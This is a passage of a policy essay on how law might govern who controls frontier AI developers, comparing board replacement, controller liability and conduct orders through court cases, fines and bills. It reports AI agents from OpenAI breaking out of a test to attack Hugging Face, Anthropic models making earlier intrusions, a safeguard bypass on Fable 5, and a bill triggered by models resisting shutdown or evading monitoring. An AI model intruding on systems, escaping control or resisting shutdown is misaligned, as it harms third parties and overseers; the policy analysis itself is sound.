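A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation but had quietly dropped that status by May 2024.

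Even an attorney general with a good claim might not get the remedy she wanted. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, a Tesla shareholder challenged Musk's 2018 pay package. The Court of Chancery cancelled the package, then worth about $56 billion, in January 2024 after finding that Musk had controlled the negotiations. Delaware's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. The court left the finding of breach in place and awarded the shareholder $1 in damages, but held that the lower court should not have rescinded the deal because Musk had already done six years of work that could not be returned to him.

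OpenAI would rely on this if anyone tried to undo its 2025 restructuring. Since then, investors have bought shares, employees have earned them, and the company has signed contracts worth many billions of dollars. A judge could not restore all of them to their earlier positions. The argument is weaker against an order that only replaces directors from now on, because such an order cancels nothing that anyone has earned. *Tornetta* therefore gives an attorney general reason to seek new directors rather than try to undo the restructuring.

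A federal court showed similar caution about Google in September 2025. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled a year earlier that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused, saying the government had overreached because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He instead banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides have appealed.

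The sale would not have changed who controls Alphabet, so a request to remove a founder would presumably face at least as much resistance. Mehta's reasoning suggests that a judge would look for evidence that the controller used control to bring about the breach, for example by overruling the safety staff or dismissing a director who objected. In his complaint, Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth before safety. A judge who fully agreed with him could still conclude that monitoring and a secure test environment would fix the problem, and leave the Foundation's board unchanged.

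## The case for making controllers pay instead of removing them

Replacing a board is one way to change how a company weighs danger against profit. Another is to leave control where it is and make the person who holds it pay for any disaster. No regulator would then have to decide who is fit to run a frontier developer. Controllers would decide how much risk to take, knowing they would pay if they judged it badly.

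The main obstacle to making controllers pay is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose whatever they put into a company but do not owe its debts. The scholars who want to change this rule for controllers are writing about companies in general. They want controllers to pay rather than be removed, so any loss of control would be a side effect of the debt.

### A $500 billion disaster

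Suppose a model causes $500 billion of harm and a court finds its developer liable for all of it. By then the company has $60 billion of assets left. Its controller owns 10% of the equity and has $200 billion of wealth outside the company.

Under limited liability, the victims share the $60 billion and bear the remaining $440 billion in losses. The controller's shares become worthless, but the controller owes nothing more. Under pro rata liability, each shareholder owes a share of the shortfall proportional to their equity, so the controller owes $44 billion. Under full controller liability, the controller owes the whole $440 billion but can pay only $200 billion, and is ruined.

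The rule also affects whether the controller takes the risk. Say the release brings in $20 billion of profit, which the company pays out as dividends before anything goes wrong. If profit is a fair measure of the model's benefits, the release is worthwhile for society only if the chance of disaster is below 4%, since 4% of $500 billion is $20 billion. The controller receives $2 billion of the dividends and, under limited liability, risks only a tenth of the company's $60 billion, or $6 billion. The controller therefore expects to gain from the release as long as the chance of disaster is below one in three.

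| Rule | Controller pays, beyond the lost shares | Most the victims could recover | Chance of disaster at which the controller stops gaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Nothing | $60 billion | 33% |
| Pro rata liability | $44 billion | $500 billion, if every shareholder pays | 4% |
| Full controller liability | $200 billion of the $440 billion owed | $260 billion | 1% |

Pro rata liability looks ideal here only because the controller bears a tenth of the harm and gets a tenth of the profit. Controllers often get more than their share. If the release were also worth $3 billion to another company that the controller owned outright, the break-even chance would rise to 10% under pro rata liability but would be 2.4% under full liability.

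The example overstates the problem in one respect, because a developer's shares are usually worth far more than its assets would fetch after a disaster. If this company's shares had been worth $600 billion, the controller would have had $60 billion to lose, and even under limited liability the gamble would have stopped being profitable once the risk of disaster reached about 3%. A founder with a valuable stake therefore already has a strong reason to be careful. That reason is weakest when the shares are worth little, when the founder has sold most of them, or when the possible harm is many times the company's market value.

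The law also doesn't generally require companies to keep enough money to pay damages. LoPucki (2026) points out in *Against Limited Liability* that no generally applicable law sets a minimum level of capital or requires liability insurance, and concludes that "tort liability is optional" for a company's owners. A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, that the victim can sue over without having a contract.

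### Piercing the veil in Delaware

In exceptional cases, courts can already make owners pay their company's debts, which is called piercing the corporate veil. In Delaware, a court must find that the owner and the company operated as a single economic entity and that respecting their separation would be unjust. Judges consider whether the company was solvent and had enough capital for its business, whether it observed formalities such as board meetings and separate accounts, whether the owner siphoned off its money, and whether it was a facade for the owner. The injustice must come from misuse of the corporate form. An unpaid judgment is not enough, because otherwise every creditor of an insolvent company could meet this requirement.

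A court would have few grounds for making the controllers of a well-funded developer pay. Such a company has audited accounts, directors who meet, and outside investors who would object if the founder took its cash for himself. The $60 billion company in the example has more capital than almost any business needs, so a judge would probably consider it adequately funded even though the harm was eight times larger. In any case, LoPucki notes that too little capital is not a sufficient ground by itself.

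*A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Mendelson, 2002) quotes a 1999 opinion by Judge Richard Posner, who knew of no jurisdiction that had accepted stopping hazardous businesses from pushing their costs onto others as a reason to pierce the corporate veil, which means holding shareholders liable for what their company owes. In a 1991 survey of about 1,600 reported American cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found none in which a court had pierced the veil of a publicly traded company, a category that includes Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic.

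Corporate groups add further layers of protection. Someone harmed by an xAI model would have to get past xAI to hold SpaceX liable, and then past SpaceX to hold Musk liable. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, bars courts from holding shareholders liable on the grounds that their company neglected corporate formalities.

### Owners and officers who do the harm themselves

A parent company can also be liable for its own conduct, without a court piercing the corporate veil. The leading case is *United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1998. A subsidiary had polluted the site of a chemical plant in Michigan, and the federal government wanted the parent, later renamed Bestfoods, to help pay for the clean-up. The Court held that owning a subsidiary, choosing its directors and supervising its finances do not make a parent liable for the subsidiary's pollution.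 But a parent that manages the polluting operations, or decides how the plant will comply with environmental rules, is itself liable as an operator.

*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution statute, so it would apply to an AI case only by analogy. Under its reasoning, Alphabet would not owe damages for harm caused by a Google model merely because it owns Google, but it might if Alphabet's own executives had overruled Google's safety staff and ordered the release.

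Officers are also liable for torts they personally commit or direct, even when acting for the company, but holding the office is not enough to make them liable. A chief executive who ordered a release after reading that the model had failed its safety tests could therefore be sued. The victims would still have to prove that the executive owed them a duty of care and that the order caused their losses. Delaware's 2025 protections for controllers would not block the claim, because they do not cover liability to third parties. Glynn (2004), in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, proposed going further and making corporate officers vicariously liable for the company's torts, even when they are not personally at fault.

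These doctrines apply to people who took part in the decision. They are much harder to apply to a founder who stays out of the details or a foundation that approves whatever management sends it.

Even a successful claim would not directly change who controls the company. Piercing the veil makes the owner liable to the victims alongside the company, but a founder who can pay keeps the shares, the votes and the power to choose the board. If the founder cannot pay, creditors may take the shares, and the founder may then lose control too.

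### Proposals to make controllers liable

LoPucki traces the modern debate to 1985, when Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel defended limited liability. They argued that without it, a person with a few hundred dollars of stock could owe billions. Investors would have to check how rich their fellow shareholders were, since the richest would end up paying for everyone, and owning small stakes in many companies would no longer be safe.

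Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman replied in 1991 with the pro rata rule, under which an investor who owned a millionth of the company would owe a millionth of the shortfall, even if other investors couldn't pay their shares. This would protect small investors from having to cover what others owed, but it would make the money harder to collect. Victims of a large listed company might need to file hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, and some of the shares would belong to foreign entities beyond the court's reach.

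Mendelson would make any shareholder with the capacity to control a company fully liable for its torts and statutory violations, while small shareholders would keep limited liability. She argues that controlling shareholders know more about the business than other shareholders, can take benefits from it that others do not get, and can override managers, who tend to be cautious because their jobs depend on the company's survival. A company with a controlling shareholder will therefore probably push more of its costs onto outsiders than one with scattered owners. Mendelson thinks courts could adopt her rule by building on veil-piercing, without new legislation.

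LoPucki prefers a federal statute, and names artificial intelligence among the new technologies that could make limited liability more destructive. LoPucki would base liability on actual control rather than the capacity to control, and extend it to controllers who own no shares. The person in control at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, rather than the person in control when the harm occurred. A founder who released a dangerous model and then sold their stake would still be liable two years later. Controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the jurisdiction of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States.

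The choice between actual control and capacity to control would matter at several frontier developers. Page and Brin can together choose Alphabet's board but no longer run the company. Mendelson's rule would probably cover them if a court treated them as acting together, while under LoPucki's they could argue that others had made the decision. The OpenAI Foundation could make the same argument, citing critics who call its control illusory. A test of actual control rewards controllers who keep their distance, but it is fairer to those who had no part in the decision.

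Neither rule suits mission guardians well, because they have little to pay with. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI, which would be worth little after a disaster. Anthropic's Trust owns a single share. A law could make the trustees personally liable instead, but few people would accept a position that gave them no share of the profits and could leave them owing hundreds of billions of dollars. Controller liability would work best against the rich founders who control Google, Meta and xAI.

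Mendelson worries most that her proposal could deter useful activities when insurance is unavailable. In the last row of the table, for example, a controller who stood to lose everything would refuse releases with a 2% or 3% chance of disaster, even though society should want those releases on these assumptions. The worry applies to frontier developers because Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic incident could be uninsurable.

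Congress took nearly the opposite approach to a similar problem with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it, but that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

Verstein, a law professor at UCLA, blames the states, which compete for incorporation fees and so gain by offering owners more protection while victims bear the cost. His alternative, "incorporation responsibility", would make states bear the costs of the limited liability they grant. Delaware might then require a frontier developer to have more capital or insurance before incorporating there, though a state could hardly cover a $440 billion shortfall.

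### What California and the Future of Life Institute proposed

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest to writing a version of this into AI law. Its final text would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure obstructed efforts to recover penalties or damages or obtain an injunction.

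The clause would have relaxed the Delaware test for a developer that put its riskiest work in an empty subsidiary. It would have done little against the $60 billion company in the example, which was not hiding anything. It also referred to affiliated entities, so a founder could have argued that it did not cover individuals. An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended in June 2024, required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. A false certificate could have led to that executive's prosecution, whatever the company's structure.

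A newer model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make it easier to win against a developer by imposing strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness or a defect. It would apply if a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Each frontier developer in the chain that produced the model would be liable for the whole amount, including, for five years, harm from foreseeable uses of openly released weights. Liability would fall on the companies that train or control the models, so a victim who won a $500 billion judgment against a company with $60 billion could still collect only $60 billion from it. A legislature could combine strict liability for the company with LoPucki's rule for its controller, but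 the institute's proposal does not depend on it.

### The European fine on Elon Musk

EU competition law can already make a controller pay for a company's breach. It treats companies under common control as one "undertaking" if they act as a single economic unit. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the law presumes that the parent exercises decisive influence over it and holds the parent liable for its violations, unless the parent rebuts the presumption. The parent can be liable even if it has not misused the corporate form.

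In December 2025 the Commission applied this reasoning to X, Musk's social network, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It fined X €120 million for misleading users with its paid "verified" badge, keeping a defective advertising archive and obstructing researchers. Article 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) makes X's Irish company, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can collect the whole fine from any one of them.

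The decision therefore applied both to Musk personally and to the parent company of his AI laboratory, which had become X's owner only that March. The Commission had at first treated a wider "Musk Group" as the provider of X, including SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company, but it left those three out of the final decision. SpaceX bought xAI two months later, so it now owns one of the companies that owe the fine.

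The European Commission reasoned that enforcement can work only if the law binds whoever makes the final strategic decisions. Much of the evidence against Musk came from his own posts, in which he had announced the return of the paid badge and defended the end of free access to X's data. Both were part of the violations. A founder who announces model releases on social media could create similar evidence.

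The law allowed a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of the whole economic unit under Musk's control. X supplied turnover figures only for X Holdings, and the Commission's fine was below 6% of even that turnover. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine was lower than expected and not based on the revenues of his other businesses. At SpaceX's listing valuation, even a 30% stake in the company would be worth almost 4,000 times the fine.

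The public knows this reasoning only because the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released the decision, according to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). The courts may reject it. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three challenges filed on 16 February 2026, one of them by Musk. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings argues that the single-unit doctrine is a narrow exception to personal liability and that nothing in the Digital Services Act extends it to online platforms. It also objects to paying for a period before it existed, which seems a fair complaint about part of the fine.

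In July the Commission accepted X's proposals to correct violations that led to the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The dispute over who owes the money continued, and in September the US Justice Department asked to intervene on Musk's side, as BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine after U.S. seeks to join* (2026) reported.

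Even if the Commission wins, the same approach may be harder under the AI Act. The Commission relied on the Digital Services Act not defining "provider". The AI Act does define it, as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A controller could argue that this definition covers only the company. The Commission could answer that a founder who orders a model and decides on its release has had it developed.

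### How Purdue Pharma's owners lost the company

Liability can remove owners without any law that mentions control, as it did at Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue and long dominated its board. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about the drug's risk of addiction. Over roughly the next decade, the family took about $11 billion out of the company. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

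In an American bankruptcy, shareholders normally keep nothing unless creditors are paid in full or agree otherwise. Purdue Pharma's creditors included states, cities and people harmed by opioids, and their claims far exceeded its assets. Its owners, the Sackler family, offered to give up the company and pay billions in return for protection from further lawsuits. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that plan, five to four, because it would have protected the family even from claimants who had not agreed.

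A bankruptcy judge approved a replacement plan in November 2025. Under it, the Sackler family would pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and give up ownership of Purdue, and a new company with a public purpose, Knoa Pharma, would take over the business. No court pierced Purdue's corporate veil. The family agreed to pay because it faced claims over its members' own conduct and the money it had withdrawn from the company.

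The same would probably happen to the developer in the example. It would owe $500 billion and have $60 billion in assets, so its shareholders would lose their entire investment even under limited liability, and the controller would eventually lose control. Suppliers of computing power with unpaid contracts could claim against the same assets as the victims.

Purdue's owners kept their company for 12 years between the guilty plea and the bankruptcy, and it took another six years to settle who would own it next. A company's existing board normally stays in charge during a reorganisation unless the court appoints a trustee, so a founder's chosen directors could keep training models for some time after the disaster. If the victims were due to be paid from future profits, as many of Purdue's are, they would have a financial interest in the developer releasing more models.

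### Harm first, payment later

Controllers would pay only after people have been hurt. Supporters of liability reply that a controller who expects to pay will take care beforehand, as drivers and factory owners are supposed to. This assumes that the controller believes the risk is real and has enough wealth for the threat to matter. In the example, the controller is ruined once the harm passes $260 billion, and so would lose the same amount whether the harm was $500 billion or $5 trillion. Full controller liability raises the point beyond which extra harm costs the controller nothing, but does not remove it. After the worst outcomes that the developers themselves describe, no court would be left to enforce a judgment.

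Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has suggested as a partial remedy that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to being much worse, so that developers would pay for uninsurable risks while they still could. His proposal concerns developers, but a controller liable for the company's debts would share the cost.

Causation is another obstacle. If a criminal uses a model to help design a weapon, the victims have to show that the model made a difference and that the developer should be held responsible for the criminal's choice. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about testing and governance at AI laboratories makes liability hard to establish. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

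Safety commitments could help victims where liability still depends on negligence. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight for this reason. If a developer released a model in breach of its own published threshold, the breach would be useful evidence for its victims.

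A controller would owe nothing for a breach that harms nobody. Nobody has shown that xAI's release of its coding model harmed anyone, for example, so controller liability would have cost Musk nothing. The attack on Hugging Face did cause damage, but OpenAI could presumably pay for it out of its own funds. Making OpenAI's controller liable would matter only if the damage exceeded what the company could pay.

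The European fine avoids this limit because it punishes the violation itself. The Commission did not have to show that X's badge had cost any user money before it fined Musk. A legislature that wanted controllers to pay for broken safety commitments, and not only for disasters, would need a much larger personal fine of this kind.

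## The case for restraining conduct and leaving control where it is

The state could forbid the dangerous act itself, such as releasing a dangerous model, running it with weak safeguards or failing to secure its weights against theft. A fine on the developer's controller does not shut the model down, and a new board does so only if it chooses to. On this view, it hardly matters who owns the developer, because a model that helps an amateur attack a power grid does the same damage whoever elects the directors.

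An order against a model can take effect within hours, whereas the Tropicana's change of owner took 27 months. A regulator that turns out to be wrong can withdraw the order, but a founder can't easily get back a company that someone else has bought. The regulator does not need to find a successor, and the mission guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic keep their powers. Judges also seem more comfortable with such orders, as Judge Mehta was when he refused to make Google sell Chrome.

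American law gives the government few clear powers of this kind. In an interview quoted in the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake.

### Three proposals from the summer of 2026

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, set out ways for a government agency to block or deter dangerous deployments. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. In August, Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) proposed a new corporate crime.

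| | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch Act | Slabe's corporate offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Missing or inadequate safety reports or evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A model resists shutdown, hides from monitoring, escapes control, or unintentionally causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | An AI system causes harm above a set threshold |
| Who decides | A federal agency, perhaps only through a court | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with court review afterwards | A criminal court |
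| Sanctions | Fines, a ban on deploying further models, limits on existing ones | Slowdown or shutdown; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Conviction, withdrawal of the model, a supervised compliance programme |
| Status in December 2026 | A company's proposal, not a bill | In the House Homeland Security Committee | An opinion article, not a bill |

Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies covered. Civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and global revenue, though Anthropic does not specify a percentage.

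The company offers several options for the blocking power. Under one, the agency could use the power only if it showed that the developer had failed to complete the required reports or evaluation, that the outside evaluator had a conflict of interest, was unqualified, or had too little time or access, or that the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk.

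Under Anthropic's proposal, breaking its own safety framework would not by itself expose a developer to a deployment ban. xAI could have been barred from deploying its coding model only if the company's risk assessment or an evaluator had found a significant catastrophic risk. xAI would have had to certify each year that it followed its framework, and could have faced a penalty for a material misrepresentation. The proposal also relies heavily on evaluators. Anthropic admits that developers may seek out lenient ones, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases.

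Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged the proposals far stricter than anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds weaken that accusation somewhat, since they exempt most start-ups.

The Kill Switch Act is closer to becoming law and covers less. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to keep the technical means to stop their systems. After an incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days,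 the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A developer with $73 billion in yearly revenue takes in $200 million a day, and defying an emergency order would cost it at most a tenth of that. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a judge to enforce the order. A company that disobeyed the judge would be in contempt of court.

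Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left any such environment when they reached the internet. A court might accept this, but it would be simpler for Congress to amend the definition. The Secretary also could not use the emergency power until an incident had occurred, even if a model looked dangerous.

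The offence Slabe proposes would cover internal testing more clearly. He adapts a 2023 British law under which a large organisation commits a crime if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In his version, the prosecution would have to show that the company developed and deployed an AI system that caused serious harm. Deployment would include internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

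A broken safety commitment would be useful evidence against that defence, although Slabe does not make breach part of the offence. He puts the burden of proof on the company because it has the evidence. He gives no figure for the harm threshold or the fine, and accepts that offences like this rarely produce convictions. He aims to change how companies behave before anyone is charged.

Lieu hopes to pass his bill before 3 January 2027, when any bill that Congress has not passed lapses. Brett Guthrie, a senior House Republican, has also backed a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. But the Republican senator John Kennedy wants the companies, not the government, to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

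If the bill lapses, its prospects may improve, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and Lieu joins the House leadership in January. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, incident reports and audits. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican co-author.

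### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the federal government stopped two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without using any of these laws. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees working in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced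 that the company would disable both models for all customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept running.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated.

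Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

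Commerce often sends such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown raises several doubts about its legality. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. The second ground concerned particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners everywhere.

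No court settled these doubts before the controls ended. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued only days before Lutnick relented.

On 26 June he allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also caused Fable 5 to refuse more harmless coding requests.

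Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," as quoted in Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The letter contains no criteria for deciding whether either has happened and no procedure for Anthropic to contest the decision.

The government made two Anthropic models unavailable worldwide within hours and got new safeguards within three weeks, while the company's directors and shareholders kept all their powers. The June order did not punish a broken safety commitment, but under the letter that ended it, a future breach would be grounds for halting the models again. This is probably the closest the federal government has come to the sanction that advocates of conduct remedies want.

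It was also a poor example of one in several respects. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off American hospitals and software firms. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the Commerce bureau responsible told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to. Some observers suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic for political reasons. Because Anthropic obeyed at once, the episode offers little evidence of how an order would work against a controller who resisted.

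### Wells Fargo's seven-year cap

Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, spent years under a conduct order that it badly wanted lifted. To meet sales targets, its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank was fined a total of $185 million in 2016, but regulators were still not satisfied that it had fixed its management.

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk controls. The bank could still take deposits and make loans within that limit. It also agreed to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year, and the Federal Reserve criticised the board's oversight in a letter. But the Federal Reserve did not choose the new directors or change anyone's voting rights, so the shareholders kept control.

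Wells Fargo's managers first expected the asset cap to last about a year, but it lasted until June 2025. In that time JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion of assets to more than $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo did not grow. Tim Sloan, the chief executive when the cap began, left in 2019, and the board replaced him with an outsider, Charles Scharf, who rebuilt the bank's controls. Progress was slow, and in 2022 the bank agreed to pay another $3.7 billion over mishandled loans and accounts, including some from the years under the cap.

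Unlike a fine, the cap cost Wells Fargo more every year, and the bank could end it only by fixing the problem. The Federal Reserve could check compliance using accounts the bank already had to file. The bank also had no controlling shareholder (its largest investor in 2018, Berkshire Hathaway, held about a tenth of the shares), so directors who failed to get the cap lifted risked losing their seats.

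A regulator could copy this for AI by limiting the computing power a developer may use for training, or by forbidding it to release a more capable model until an outside reviewer confirms that it follows its safety framework. Anthropic's proposed ban on further deployments works much the same way. Seven years of such limits would ruin most frontier developers, so they would have more reason than a bank to comply quickly, but also to challenge the order in court.

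### Facebook's order of 2019

Facebook, now Meta, had a controlling shareholder whom the other shareholders could not outvote. In 2012 the company accepted a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order not to mislead users about privacy. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million users. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year.

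The settlement also required Facebook to create a board committee on privacy whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own, and to give an outside assessor access to its privacy programme. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally every quarter and could face penalties for a false certificate. But he kept about 58% of the votes and remained chairman and chief executive. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that the deal did little to change the incentives that had led to the violations.

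In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken both orders. It said the company had misled parents about whom their children could contact through its Messenger Kids app, and about how much user data it gave app developers. The assessor had also found serious gaps in the privacy programme. The agency proposed to bar Meta from profiting from minors' data, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed compliance. Meta denied the allegations and challenged the agency's procedure in court. Some of the alleged conduct dated from before the 2019 settlement, so it is stronger evidence that the first order failed than that the second did.

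### When a controller outlasts the order

Zuckerberg owned roughly an eighth of Facebook, so his share of the one-time $5 billion penalty was about $600 million. Afterwards the FTC relied on a compliance programme that Facebook's own employees ran, under a chief executive whom no other shareholder could remove. At Wells Fargo, the cost of the sanction kept rising, and the people who could get it lifted risked losing their jobs if they didn't.

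Two companies are too few to prove that control made the difference. Banks also regularly need their regulators' permission to open branches or buy competitors, while Facebook needed no licence from the FTC. A company with a dominant controller will sometimes comply. In July 2026, X offered corrections that the European Commission accepted, even though Musk was still disputing the fine.

A conduct order seems most likely to work when outsiders can see the forbidden act and the penalty for disobeying keeps growing. An order to switch off a public model meets the first condition, because thousands of customers would notice within minutes if the model came back. A promise to build a better safety culture meets neither condition, and whoever controls the developer can wait until the regulator's staff or priorities change.

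### Repeat offenders and training behind closed doors

Someone who favours removing controllers would say that fines become a cost of doing business. Suppose a developer earns an extra $3 billion by releasing a model three months early, in breach of a safety commitment, and has an even chance of a $1 billion fine. The expected fine is $500 million, so the developer profits from the breach and will profit from the next one too. Revenue-based fines that rise with each violation would reduce this problem, and a ban on further releases would reduce it more, because the developer would lose the income it broke the rule to get. This objection is therefore much stronger against fines than against orders to stop.

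But the regulator has to discover and prove each new breach before it can order a stop, so restraining conduct fails if even one dangerous decision by the controller goes unnoticed.

Training makes this worse because much of it happens out of sight. Anyone can test a public model on the day of its release, but only the developer knows what it is training or how it uses unreleased models internally. Hugging Face detected the July attack before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Slabe notes that Anthropic found three earlier intrusions by its own models only when that attack prompted it to review its records. He also cites a legal analysis that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the attack. The public learned of these incidents largely because the companies chose to disclose them, and a regulator would most want to stop a controller who hides them.

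Conduct law can forbid training as well as release. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes companion bills, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, both still in committee. The House version would halt training runs above 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. For a founder, that ban would be close to removal if the law also suspended his votes.

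Changing a company's controller would not make its training easier to detect, because a new owner could hide it too. To enforce a training ban under any owner, a regulator would need inspectors inside the company or reliable records of its computing use, and either would also let it catch a founder who disobeyed. Removing the controller helps most when inspectors have already caught him concealing work or defying an order to stop, because the regulator then has good reason to expect him to do it again.

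## The case against letting the state decide who controls an AI developer

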